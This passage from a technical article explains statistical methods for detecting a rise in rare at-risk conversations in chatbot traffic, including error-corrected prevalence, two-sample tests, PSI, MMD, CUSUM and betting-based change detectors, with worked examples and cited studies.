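With a group this rare, the corrected figure depends heavily on the specificity. If the true specificity were 98.9% and the operator still used 99%, the formula would give a first-period prevalence of 0.31% instead of 0.2%. An error in the sensitivity changes the estimate far less. If the true sensitivity were 80%, the estimate would be 0.18%. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Pinterest, where they plan their human checks mainly around items that don't break the rules. Measuring a small false-positive rate requires many such items. With 10,000 hand-checked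 non-cases, the uncertainty in the specificity alone would give the corrected prevalence a standard error of about 0.11 percentage points, more than half of the 0.2% the operator is trying to measure.

The absolute rise is much easier to estimate than the prevalence itself. If the classifier's error rates are the same in both periods, the false-positive terms cancel in the numerator:

$$\pi_1-\pi_0=\frac{\text{flagged share}_1-\text{flagged share}_0}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

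The rise is 0.8 percentage points whether the true specificity is 99% or 98.9%. The ratio is less reliable, because using the wrong specificity would change the estimate from a fivefold rise to about 3.6-fold. An operator that has checked few non-cases should therefore report the change in percentage points and be cautious about claiming that a group has grown fivefold.

Small samples add noise. A company with 5,000 conversations a week would expect about 59 flags a week in the first period. Chance alone would bring the number below 50 in roughly one week in nine, and the formula would then return a negative prevalence.

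The correction also breaks down when the classifier is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. If the classifier flags nothing, there is nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case among automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, and concludes that a flag rate near zero gives no information about the true prevalence when the classifier misses most cases.

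A corrected estimate can still be imprecise. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the formula to two groups in an evaluation of language models and included the uncertainty in both error rates in the result. The interval for the difference between the groups ran from −0.146 to +0.197, so the data could not show which group had the higher rate.

### When the labelling model changes

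If an operator replaces its labelling model, the flagged share can change even though the users have not. The table shows what three labelling models with the same 90% sensitivity would flag:

| Specificity of the labelling model | Share flagged when 0.2% are at-risk | Share flagged when 1% are at-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.18% | 1.89% |
| 98.3% | 1.88% | 2.58% |
| 99.5% | 0.68% | 1.40% |

Switching from the first model to the second raises the flagged share from 1.18% to 1.88%, almost exactly as much as a real fivefold rise in at-risk conversations would. Switching to a better model can also make a real increase look minor. If the operator switches from the first model to the third while at-risk conversations increase fivefold, the flagged share rises only from 1.18% to 1.40%.

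Differences of this size between models are realistic. Dobi and colleagues compared several models on expert-labelled content. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 18 percentage points more of the violating items than Claude Opus 4.6, and its false-positive rate was 6 points higher. The gap in false positives would probably be smaller on ordinary traffic, where fewer items are borderline, but the table shows that a gap of less than one point is enough to mislead.

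Pinterest therefore fixes the version of its labelling model where it can, and tests every update against expert labels. Fixing the version only postpones the problem if the provider eventually withdraws it. Clio has the same weakness, because Anthropic planned to keep moving it to the latest Claude models. A new model may summarise the same conversations differently and so change the clusters.

Relabelling old samples shows whether a change in the counts comes from the labelling model or from the traffic. The operator keeps a random sample of conversations from the baseline period and runs the new labelling model on both that sample and current traffic. Suppose the old model flagged 118 of 10,000 baseline conversations, and the new one flags 188 of 10,000 current ones. If the new model also flags about 188 of the baseline sample, the change of model explains the apparent rise. If it flags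 only 118, the traffic has changed. Pinterest records the model, prompt and policy version behind every label, and periodically relabels old data to keep its series comparable. When an alert fires, Pinterest relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting the change as real.

Relabelling works only while the old conversations still exist, and it can't detect that an unchanged labelling model makes more mistakes on new users. If students brought enough essays on Sylvia Plath to lower the specificity from 99% to 98.3%, the flag rate would rise to 1.88% even if no more people were at risk. Relabelling the baseline sample would give the same results as before, because it contains few such essays. To catch this, the operator must have people label a new random sample of current traffic and estimate the error rates again. Pinterest does this continuously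 by sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers.

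## Comparing the traffic of two periods

Counts from two periods almost never match exactly, even when the users are the same, because each sample contains different conversations by chance. A two-sample test calculates the *p*-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Analysts usually call a difference significant if its *p*-value is below 5%. The power of a test is its probability of giving a significant result when the traffic has changed. Tests can compare a single label, all topics or the full text. The broader the comparison, the more conversations it usually takes to detect growth in a small group.

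### One label or many categories

An operator that already labels at-risk conversations can compare their share in the two periods. For 5% significance and 80% power, the number of conversations it needs from each period is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[\pi_0(1-\pi_0)+\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\big]}{(\pi_1-\pi_0)^2}$$

Here π₀ and π₁ are the two prevalences, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. For a rise from 0.2% to 1%, *n* is about 1,460. Samples of that size would contain only about 3 at-risk conversations in the first period and 15 in the second. The calculation assumes perfect labels. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would raise *n* to about 4,700.

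The comparison also assumes that conversations are independent. If a company sees ten at-risk conversations a week, all ten might come from two people, and one more such user would raise the count by 50%. Taking only one conversation per user avoids this problem, but the result then describes users instead of traffic.

The chi-square test extends the comparison to any number of categories. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, an early comparison of methods for detecting changes in a model's inputs, give the formula:

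$$X^2=\sum_{\text{periods}}\;\sum_{\text{categories}}\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

*O* is the observed count in a category, and *E* is the count expected if both periods had the same shares. With 10,000 conversations from each period, the operator would observe 20 and 100 at-risk conversations, compared with an expected 60 in each. X² is then 53.7, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84.

Adding categories lets the test respond to changes in any of them, but each one also adds random variation. With 24 categories, the number in OpenAI's topic prompt, the threshold rises to 35.2. The test then needs almost three times as many conversations to detect the same rise, even if at-risk conversations have their own category. It cannot detect a change within a category.

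### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current borrowers still resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model. With *q* for a category's share in the baseline and *p* for its current share, the formula is

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_{j}(p_j-q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the customary reading: a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper level at 0.2.

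For the running example, the PSI is

$$(0.01-0.002)\ln\frac{0.01}{0.002}+(0.99-0.998)\ln\frac{0.99}{0.998}\approx 0.013$$

So a fivefold rise in at-risk conversations counts as "no substantial change". The PSI would reach 0.1 only if the at-risk share rose to about 3.6%, or 18 times the baseline, and 0.2 only if it rose to about 6%. The formula multiplies the change in each category's share by the logarithm of the ratio of its new share to its old one, so a small group contributes little even when it grows a lot.

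Fixed alarm levels also don't account for sample size. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records that had not changed. With an alarm level of 0.2, the PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records per day, and on fewer than two days with 200. With ten equal categories and 50 records, chance produces an average PSI of about 0.18. With two categories and 100,000 conversations from each period, chance would rarely produce a PSI above 0.0001. The running example's PSI of 0.013 would then be overwhelming evidence of a change, although it is far below the alarm level.

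One remedy, described by du Pisanie and colleagues, is to simulate many samples from the baseline shares and set the alarm level at the PSI value that only 5% of them exceed. Another is to turn PSI into a statistical test by using the standard errors given in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025).

The PSI becomes infinite if a category is empty in one of the periods, so a single conversation in a new category can trigger an alarm. The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids this by comparing each period's shares with the average of the two, and it always lies between 0 and 1. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft uses it in a productivity suite with hundreds of millions of users. Microsoft labels each interaction along 21 dimensions, such as intent, tone and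 length, mostly with a language model. Only these labels leave the live system, so engineers can compare real traffic with their test sets without reading any conversations.

For each dimension, Levit and colleagues convert the distance into an alignment score. A score of 1 means identical shares, 0 means no more similarity than randomly shuffled shares would have, and two-thirds or higher counts as "good". If one dimension recorded only whether a conversation was at-risk, the fivefold rise would give it a score of 0.91. If the other 20 dimensions had not changed and all 21 had equal weight, the overall score would be about 0.996. Such a high score is reasonable for keeping test sets representative, which is Microsoft's purpose for the system, but a safety team would need to look at the at-risk label separately.

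### Comparing embeddings

Embeddings allow an operator to compare conversations without choosing categories in advance. The simplest way is to assign new conversations to the baseline's *k*-means clusters and compare each cluster's share. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, did this for search queries on an online design platform, comparing 1.3 million new queries from two and a half months with a baseline of 500,000. The distance from the baseline jumped in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of the increase came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English queries, because the company had changed how it processed such queries.

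Gupta and colleagues found little gain in sensitivity beyond six to ten clusters, but their experiments involved large changes, such as a sample in which 60% of the posts were about science. With ten equal clusters, the at-risk conversations might all fall into one cluster. The fivefold rise would then increase that cluster's share of traffic only from 10% to about 10.7%.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings directly. It uses a kernel, written κ, which is a function that scores how similar two embeddings are, from near 0 for distant ones to 1 for identical ones. With *x* for baseline conversations and *y* for current ones, the formula is

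$$\text{MMD}^2=\text{average }\kappa(x,x')+\text{average }\kappa(y,y')-2\times\text{average }\kappa(x,y)$$

If nothing has changed, conversations from different periods are as similar as conversations from the same period, and the result is close to zero. To get a *p*-value, the analyst shuffles the conversations between the periods many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a result at least as large as the original.

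With a suitable kernel and enough data, MMD can detect any kind of difference, but a small group hardly affects it. In the running example, 0.8% of the traffic changes from ordinary to at-risk, and MMD² depends on the square of that share:

$$\text{MMD}^2(\text{baseline, current})=0.008^2\times\text{MMD}^2(\text{at-risk, other})$$

The measured difference is therefore 1/15,625 of the difference between at-risk and other conversations. In samples of ordinary size, random variation in the rest of the traffic will hide a difference this small unless the kernel happens to separate the two kinds of conversation sharply.

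*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) analyses a new group mixed into a baseline. The smallest share that its tests can detect shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a share half as large takes four times the data. Embeddings with many dimensions may require even more data. Ramdas, Reddi and Póczós (2014), in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*, studied a fast version of MMD for distributions with different averages and found that its power approaches 100% if the number of samples grows faster than the number of dimensions. The full version requires a lot of computation, because 100,000 conversations from each period form about 20 billion pairs.

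MAUVE combines clustering with a different distance. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed it to measure how closely machine-written text resembles human writing. It clusters the embeddings of both samples together, which gives two sets of cluster shares, *P* and *Q*. It then compares each with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

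$$\text{KL}(P\,|\,R)=\sum_j P_j\ln\frac{P_j}{R_j}$$

Each value of λ between 0 and 1 gives one point on a curve, with coordinates exp(−*c* KL(Q|R)) and exp(−*c* KL(P|R)), where *c* is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under this curve. It equals 1 if the shares are identical and gets closer to 0 as they overlap less.

MAUVE has no *p*-value, so an operator has to compare the score with the scores of random samples from the same traffic. In WildChat, those scores averaged 0.96 for samples of 1,000 prompts. With the usual *c* of 5, a fivefold rise in at-risk conversations would lower the true score only from 1 to just above 0.999, even if the clustering separated all of them from the rest. Sampling error would hide a change that small.

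### Training a classifier to tell the periods apart

A classifier two-sample test needs no formula for distance. If a classifier can learn to tell which period a conversation comes from, the periods differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of conversations from both periods, and label the baseline ones 0 and the current ones 1.
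2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare the accuracy with 50%, the expected result if nothing has changed. With *n* test conversations, chance makes the accuracy vary by about 1/(2√*n*) in either direction.

In the running example, even the best possible classifier would barely outperform random guessing. It would guess "current" for every at-risk conversation and "baseline" for every other, so it would be right about 1% of the current conversations and 99.8% of the baseline ones, an average of 50.4%. By the power formula that Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive, an 80% chance of detecting that this accuracy is above 50% takes about 97,000 test conversations, in addition to the ones used for training.

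This weakness comes largely from using accuracy, which records only whether each guess was right, not how confident the classifier was. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) instead uses the classifier's raw output to detect changes in the mix of patients, and the same could be done with conversations. The classifier would still have to learn from very few examples what at-risk conversations have in common.

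The advantage of this test is that an analyst can rank the test conversations by the classifier's score and read the ones rated most typical of the new period. Rabanser and colleagues did this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after their tests found a difference between its official training and test sets. Many of the top-ranked images were sixes, which people had written slightly differently in the two sets. In chatbot traffic, the top-ranked conversations might include messages from people in crisis, but they might equally be questions about a newly released phone, which would make the periods easy to tell apart but have no bearing on safety.

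### Broad tests and narrow tests

The table shows how many conversations each comparison needs from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 0.2% to 1%.

| Comparison | Conversations per period |
|---|---|
| At-risk label, no errors | 1,460 |
| Chi-square test on 24 categories, one of them at-risk | 4,100 |
| Chi-square test on ten equal clusters, with at-risk conversations inside one | 56,000 |
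| Accuracy of a perfect classifier | 48,000, plus training data |

A large operator can manage any of these. But the last two figures are for a change in one group while everything else stays the same. In real traffic many things change at once, so a significant result from a broad test may have nothing to do with people at risk.

Experiments also show that broad measures can miss small changes. Singh shifted only the ages in census records with 14 features. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of a single feature, raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days after the change. MMD on default settings almost never did. *Failing Loudly* found that even changes affecting 10% of the images were hard to detect. The best method that tested features separately detected them 54% of the time with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000.

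Knowing what to look for helps most when a group is new. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) compares MMD with a test given examples of the group. With 100 times as much data, the smallest group share that MMD could detect fell by a factor of about 10. For the test with examples, it fell by a factor of about 76 in the easiest setting, and the advantage was smaller in harder settings. The advantage would also be smaller for a group already present in the baseline, because the group's earlier count varies by chance too.

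Like any fixed label, a narrow test finds only what its label covers, so an operator needs broader tests as well.

Scores from existing classifiers offer a compromise. In *Failing Loudly*, the best method overall compared the output probabilities of a classifier that already existed for another purpose. An operator could compare the full distribution of its safety classifiers' scores between the two periods, which might reveal a growing number of borderline cases before any crossed a threshold. This still might not catch people who disguise their requests. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated part of the *Failing Loudly* experiments with simpler methods. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, MMD detected only 7% of changes designed to fool an image classifier, and tests of individual features detected none.

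### Testing many groups at once

An operator that runs 100 tests at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms if nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each test must reach 0.05% instead of 5%.

With perfect labels, correcting for multiple tests raises the number of conversations needed from each period from 1,460 to only about 3,500 for 100 tests and about 4,500 for 1,000 tests. Dividing the traffic adds more to the total. If the 100 tests are for 100 countries, each country needs its own set of about 3,500 conversations per period. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that separate tests with this correction performed about as well as one test on all features together.

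The detailed results in Singh's paper list the same number of false alarms with and without the correction, so they don't support Singh's conclusion that it greatly reduces false alarms with some loss of sensitivity. The theory does predict that effect.

The correction does not help if the analyst chooses what to test after seeing the data. Among 1,000 clusters, the one that grew most will often look significant by chance. The analyst can avoid this by searching for growing clusters in one half of the conversations and testing them in the other half. Repeating the comparison every week adds more tests. Methods for continuous monitoring account for this repetition.

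### Significant changes and important ones

With enough data, almost any change is statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers go from 50% male to 50.5% male, in samples of 100,000. The *p*-value is 0.15%, but the change is too small to matter to most banks. A chatbot with millions of conversations a day will show significant changes in almost every topic.

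A *p*-value should therefore come with a measure of how large the change is, and the choice of measure matters for small groups. One option is an average of standardised changes, weighted by each category's share. Du Pisanie and colleagues consider a score above 0.1 important. The running example scores 0.18 if the only categories are "at-risk" and "other". The same traffic scores about 0.002 if "other" is divided into 23 equal topics.

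Another option is the largest relative change in any category:

$$T=\max_j\frac{|p_j-q_j|}{q_j}$$

*T* is 4 for the running example, however finely the operator divides the other traffic, and only 0.01 for the bank. *T* is less reliable for tiny categories, which often change a lot by chance. For example, a topic with two conversations in the baseline and six now has a *T* of 2. An operator could choose to raise an alarm only when a change is both significant and larger than a limit set in advance, such as a doubling of at-risk conversations.

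Neither condition shows whether the model serves the new users badly. To check this, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the examples that the classifier scores as most typical of the new data and measuring the original model's accuracy on them. In one case, their tests correctly found that two sets of photographs showed objects from different angles, but the change did not harm the accuracy of the original model, an image classifier. For a chatbot, reviewers could read the model's answers in the conversations most typical of the new data.

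### Whether a larger difference means worse answers

Seegmiller and Preum tested how differences between prompts relate to the quality of a model's answers. Their LENS study simulates a company that trains a model on prompts from some users and then serves others. They took 479,000 English prompts from WildChat, with the answers from OpenAI's models, and divided them by time, by region, and by when users joined and how much they wrote. This gave 192 combinations of training and test data.

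The study trained three small base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 models to test. Each model answered 100 prompts from a part of the data it was not trained on, such as the later months or the other region. GPT-4o judged whether its answers were better than those of the same base model trained on prompts from that part.

| Difference between training and test prompts | Average MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
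|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Overall, the models trained on the other data lost 73% of the comparisons. This figure doesn't measure how much worse their answers were, because a judge that consistently preferred slightly better answers would also produce a high loss rate. Two equally good models would each lose half of the comparisons that weren't ties. Excluding ties, the models trained on older prompts lost about 54%, so a delay alone did only slight harm on average, although the losses tended to grow with longer delays.

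MAUVE did not predict the losses well across different kinds of change. Prompts from different types of users were more alike by this measure than prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate between types of users was twice as high. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California lost 77% of the time at a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average between periods. Overlap in the training data may explain part of the gap. In the comparisons over time, the opponent trained on all months up to the test month, including the early months that the other model trained on. The comparisons between types of users had no such overlap.

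The results probably exaggerate the risk for a large commercial chatbot, because its developer trains it on far more varied data than 5,000 to 10,000 prompts from one group. They also don't show whether safeguards fail on new users. Seegmiller and Preum used a version of WildChat without its toxic conversations, and asked the judge which answer was more helpful and followed the instructions better, not which was safer.

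## Monitoring traffic continuously

An operator that repeats an ordinary two-sample test every week will eventually get a false alarm. Over a year of 52 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

Repeating a test each week on all the data collected so far causes a similar problem, which statisticians call peeking. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes peeking as stopping data collection once the *p*-value falls below the chosen level. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a trial comparing two groups of pupils with no real difference between them, and checked the result after every ten pupils per group, up to 1,000. The *p*-value fell below 5% at some point in 37.6% of the simulated trials, and more checks would have raised that figure. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) warns of the same error among companies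 that watch product experiments on a live dashboard.

A stricter significance level solves the problem only for a fixed number of tests, and monitoring has no planned end. Testing each week's data separately also leaves out the evidence from earlier weeks.

### Average run length and detection delay

Change-point detection is designed for data that keep arriving. The operator updates a running score after every conversation and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The operator can judge the method by its average run length (the average number of conversations before a false alarm) and its detection delay (the number of conversations between a real change and the alarm). A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but increases the delay.

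CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a standard method that dates from 1954. For each conversation, it compares how likely that conversation is after the suspected change with how likely it was before:

$$z_t=\ln\frac{P(\text{conversation } t\mid\text{after})}{P(\text{conversation } t\mid\text{before})}\qquad\qquad T_t=\max(0,\;T_{t-1}+z_t)$$

The score *T* starts at zero and never falls below it, so a long quiet period can't build up a deficit that later evidence would have to overcome. The operator needs to store only the latest score.

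In the running example, an at-risk conversation adds ln(0.01/0.002), or about 1.61, to the score. Any other conversation adds ln(0.99/0.998), or about −0.008. One at-risk conversation therefore cancels out about 200 others. Before the change, the average step is −0.0048, so the score stays near zero. After the change, it is

$$0.01\times1.609-0.99\times0.00805\approx0.0081$$

*Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) shows that a threshold of *b* guarantees an average run length, the average number of conversations before a false alarm, of at least *e*ᵇ. An average run length of 100,000 conversations therefore needs a threshold of ln(100,000), or about 11.5. The detection delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average gain per conversation, 11.5/0.0081, or about 1,400 conversations. About 14 of these would be at-risk conversations, compared with 3 at the old rate. A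 company with 5,000 conversations a week would get the alarm in about two days.

This calculation assumes perfect labels. With a classifier that has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the delay would be about 6,000 conversations.

The guarantee is very conservative for a group this rare. Wang and Xie's more exact approximation gives an average run length of about 35 million conversations in this example. A threshold of about 5.6 would be enough for a run length of 100,000 and would cut the delay to about 650.

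An operator can make false alarms much rarer with a fairly small increase in delay, because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the guaranteed run length. A service with a million conversations a day might want a guarantee of at most one false alarm a year on average. This requires a threshold of ln(365 million), or 19.7, which increases the delay from 1,400 to about 2,400 conversations. An operator that monitors 100 labels on the same traffic can keep the same guarantee on total false alarms by adding ln(100), or 4.6, to every threshold, which adds about 570 conversations of delay.

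### Choosing which increase to look for

CUSUM has to be set up for a specific new rate, which the operator usually doesn't know in advance. The table shows the approximate delay, in conversations, for two versions with a threshold of 11.5. One is set up for a rise in the at-risk share from 0.2% to 1%, and the other for a doubling to 0.4%.

| Actual share after the change | CUSUM set for 1% | CUSUM set for 0.4% |
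|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 50,000 | 15,000 |
| 1% | 1,400 | 2,300 |

If the operator sets CUSUM for the smallest increase that matters, it detects small increases much sooner and larger ones slightly later. The operator can also run several versions in parallel or estimate the new rate from recent data, which requires more memory and computation.

A simpler approach is to repeat a two-sample test on a sliding window of the latest conversations. This doesn't require assuming what the new rate will be, but a short window discards weak evidence before enough of it has built up. The window for the running example should hold at least 1,400 conversations, according to a rule in Wang and Xie. A window of 100 would contain about one at-risk conversation even after the fivefold rise.

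*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulation. The monitors tracked a safety classifier's scores as reworded harmful prompts began to appear in a stream of harmless ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a window of 100 prompts detected the change at least 80% of the time only when harmful prompts made up 20% or more of the stream. CUSUM reached that detection rate at 4%, with a delay of about 930 prompts. But the simulation drew the harmful prompts' scores from a fitted bell curve instead of using real scores, and started each monitor exactly when the change began. Even 4% is four times the final share of at-risk conversations in the running example.

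### The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure and e-detectors

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure uses the same comparison as CUSUM, but adds up the evidence for every possible starting date of the change instead of keeping only the strongest:

$$R_t=(1+R_{t-1})\,e^{z_t}$$

In the running example, each at-risk conversation multiplies the total by 5, and every other conversation multiplies it by about 0.992. The operator raises an alarm when *R* reaches 100,000.

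A gambling analogy explains why this threshold works. A gambler stakes a new dollar on every conversation, betting that the change has just begun, and leaves all winnings in play. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the gambler's expected wealth equals the money staked so far. The gambler has at least $100,000 at the alarm, so the average amount staked by then must be at least $100,000, which means the average run length is at least 100,000 conversations. The last conversation can multiply the wealth by no more than five, so the average run length is no more than about 500,000. This range is much closer to the target than CUSUM's 35 million.

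*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends this argument to cases where the operator can't write down exact probabilities. An e-detector is any non-negative score whose expected value, if nothing has changed, is at most the expected number of observations so far, whatever rule decides when to stop. Raising an alarm when the score reaches 1/α therefore guarantees an average of at least 1/α observations before a false alarm. Shin and colleagues recommend one e-detector, the Shiryaev–Roberts total, over CUSUM when both must use the threshold 1/α, because it always raises the alarm sooner.

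An operator might prefer to limit the chance of any false alarm, however long monitoring continues. Shin and colleagues show how to do this by starting later bets with smaller and smaller stakes. However, the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time between the start of monitoring and the change, so a monitor that has run for years without an alarm takes longer to detect a change.

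### Monitoring by betting, step by step

So far, the operator has had to decide what to count. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, developed monitors that work out what to look for as the data arrive. Their method needs a calibration set, which is a random sample from before the change. It repeats four steps for each new observation:

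1. Choose a witness function. This is a formula that should give high values to observations from after the change and low values to earlier ones. A program looks at the past stream, estimates when a change might have begun, and trains a classifier to separate the observations before and after that date. The classifier's output, between 0 and 1, is the witness function *f*.
2. Calculate the return. This is the witness function's value for the new observation *X* minus its average over the *m* observations *Z* in the calibration set:

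$$r_t=f_t(X_t)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m f_t(Z_i)$$

3. Update the wealth. The program adds one unit and multiplies the total by the result of the bet. The constant λ limits how much it can lose, and Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.5:

$$M_t=(1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda r_t)$$

4. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/α.

Suppose the witness function gives a new conversation a score of 0.9 and the calibration set an average score of 0.3. The return is 0.6, and the wealth grows by 30%. If the conversation scores 0.1 instead, the return is −0.2 and the wealth shrinks by 10%. When nothing has changed, gains and losses cancel out on average for any witness function, but only if the program chooses the function before it uses the new conversation and without using the calibration set.

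The average over the calibration set is an estimate of the true baseline average, so the guarantee becomes exact only as the set grows. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, sets of 30 worked well. Run lengths fell short of the target only with a set of 10 and a target of 10,000.

These simulations did not include a rare group, for which 30 calibration conversations would be far too few. If 0.2% of conversations are at-risk, a random set of 30 contains none of them 94% of the time. If that happens and the witness function gives 1 to at-risk conversations and 0 to all others, the calibration average is zero, so every at-risk conversation produces a gain and the others never produce a loss. With a target run length of 100,000, a false alarm would come after only about 5,000 conversations. A calibration set of many thousands would largely prevent this, but a person or a language model would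 have to label all of it.

### Three experiments with betting monitors

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes, with 30 observations in each calibration set. They used four monitors. The first used embeddings. The second used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about what might have changed and then answer them for each observation. The third was an ensemble that averaged the wealth of the first two, and the fourth used simplified features of the embeddings.

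| Data | Change | Fastest monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88% | Language-model questions, then the ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%; in a separate test, white crowns rose from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then language-model questions |
| Clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) | An update to the AI model that drafts the notes | Ensemble and embeddings |

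In the restaurant test, the language model came up with questions such as whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. The resulting monitor was only slightly slower to detect the change than one given the change's true direction. A fixed monitor that compared reviews with a written description was slow, even though the description covered the right topic. A monitor based on a one-sentence description of "a user in crisis" might also be slow.

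The UCSF test used real changes in the rheumatology department's notes, which an AI system drafted and doctors corrected. The researchers compared the corrections from the 60 days before a known update with those from the 60 days after. The questions took longer to reveal the change than the embeddings did, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts. But the hospital's AI team found the questions more useful because they gave some idea of what had changed, for example that corrections removing unneeded content had become less common.

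The researchers created much larger changes than the one in the running example. Mentions of ambiance rose by 36 percentage points, whereas at-risk conversations rise by only 0.8. The restaurant and bird streams also ended 300 observations after the change. At a prevalence of 1%, 300 conversations would include about three at-risk ones, too few for a program to work out what they have in common. The experiments therefore don't show that betting would find a rare group without help. An operator could include its at-risk label among the features, but would lose part of the advantage of a method that selects what to look for automatically.

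The language-model monitor typically cost $2.26 for a stream of 350 reviews and $13.59 for a stream of 250 clinical notes. Even at the lower rate, monitoring 100,000 conversations would cost about $650.

### Weekly cycles, school years and mixed traffic

A fixed baseline rate is unrealistic for a chatbot whose traffic changes at weekends and with the school year. Suppose the at-risk share triples to 0.6% every May, during exams. The CUSUM set for 1% would raise an alarm after about 5,000 conversations on average. The increase would be real and might deserve a response, but it would not mean that the users had changed since the previous May.

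One remedy is to use a different baseline rate for each day of the week and time of year. This requires at least a year of history with comparable labels.

Another remedy is to replace the fixed rate with a ceiling. Shin and colleagues allow the baseline to vary over time as long as it stays within stated limits. They illustrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results varied too much for a single baseline. They defined "no change" as an average margin of −1 point or worse, and looked for a rise above +1. The method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned. Similarly, a chatbot operator could define "no change" as any at-risk share up to 0.6%. The May peak would no longer cause regular false alarms. However, detecting a share of 1% would take about 10,000 conversations instead of 1,400, and a lasting rise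 from 0.2% to 0.5% would count as no change.

Ordinary traffic also varies more than the data developers use to set thresholds. Leong set a Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor's threshold using one collection of harmless prompts, then ran the monitor on a mixture that also included code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% when Leong reset the threshold using the mixture.

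Real traffic could be harder still, because Leong removed every prompt that the classifier scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing. In one run of an experiment, CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to 100%. In a second run of the same experiment, it rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Until someone explains the difference, an operator should test CUSUM on its own traffic before relying on it.

### Users who return

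The calculations above also treat each conversation as independent. Xie points out that exchanges with a language model depend on earlier ones, because people react to the answers they get. Someone who finds a chatbot comforting during a crisis may return several times that evening. Eight at-risk conversations add 12.9 to the CUSUM score, so one person could trigger the alarm on a small service.

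A ceiling doesn't solve this, because it allows conversations to depend on each other only if the chance that the next one is at-risk stays below the ceiling, whatever came before. That chance may be far higher for a few hours after a person in crisis has written.

Counting at most one conversation per user per week would limit the effect, but it requires a way to recognise returning users. If users average five conversations a week, it also discards 80% of the data, so an alarm takes about five times as long. Leong suggests sampling at the boundaries between sessions, which reduces the dependence within a session but not between sessions by the same person.

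Alternatively, the operator can keep all the data and set the threshold by replaying old traffic in its original order, so that repeated visits stay together. Leong used a similar procedure with prompts from a research dataset, running the monitor on 50 streams without a change, recording the highest score in each, and setting the threshold at the 97th percentile. In later tests, false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 9.5% across four classifiers. Fifty streams give only a rough estimate of such a high percentile, and an operator would need much more history to set a threshold for one false alarm a year.

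### Gradual growth and refreshed baselines

CUSUM assumes that the rate jumps to its new level. If the fivefold rise instead takes a year, with the share growing about 3% a week, the version set for 1% reacts slowly. Its score falls on average until the share passes 0.5%, around week 29. Before then, only a chance run of at-risk conversations would trigger the alarm. The score of the version set for 0.4% begins to climb around week 12, which is another reason to set CUSUM for a small increase.

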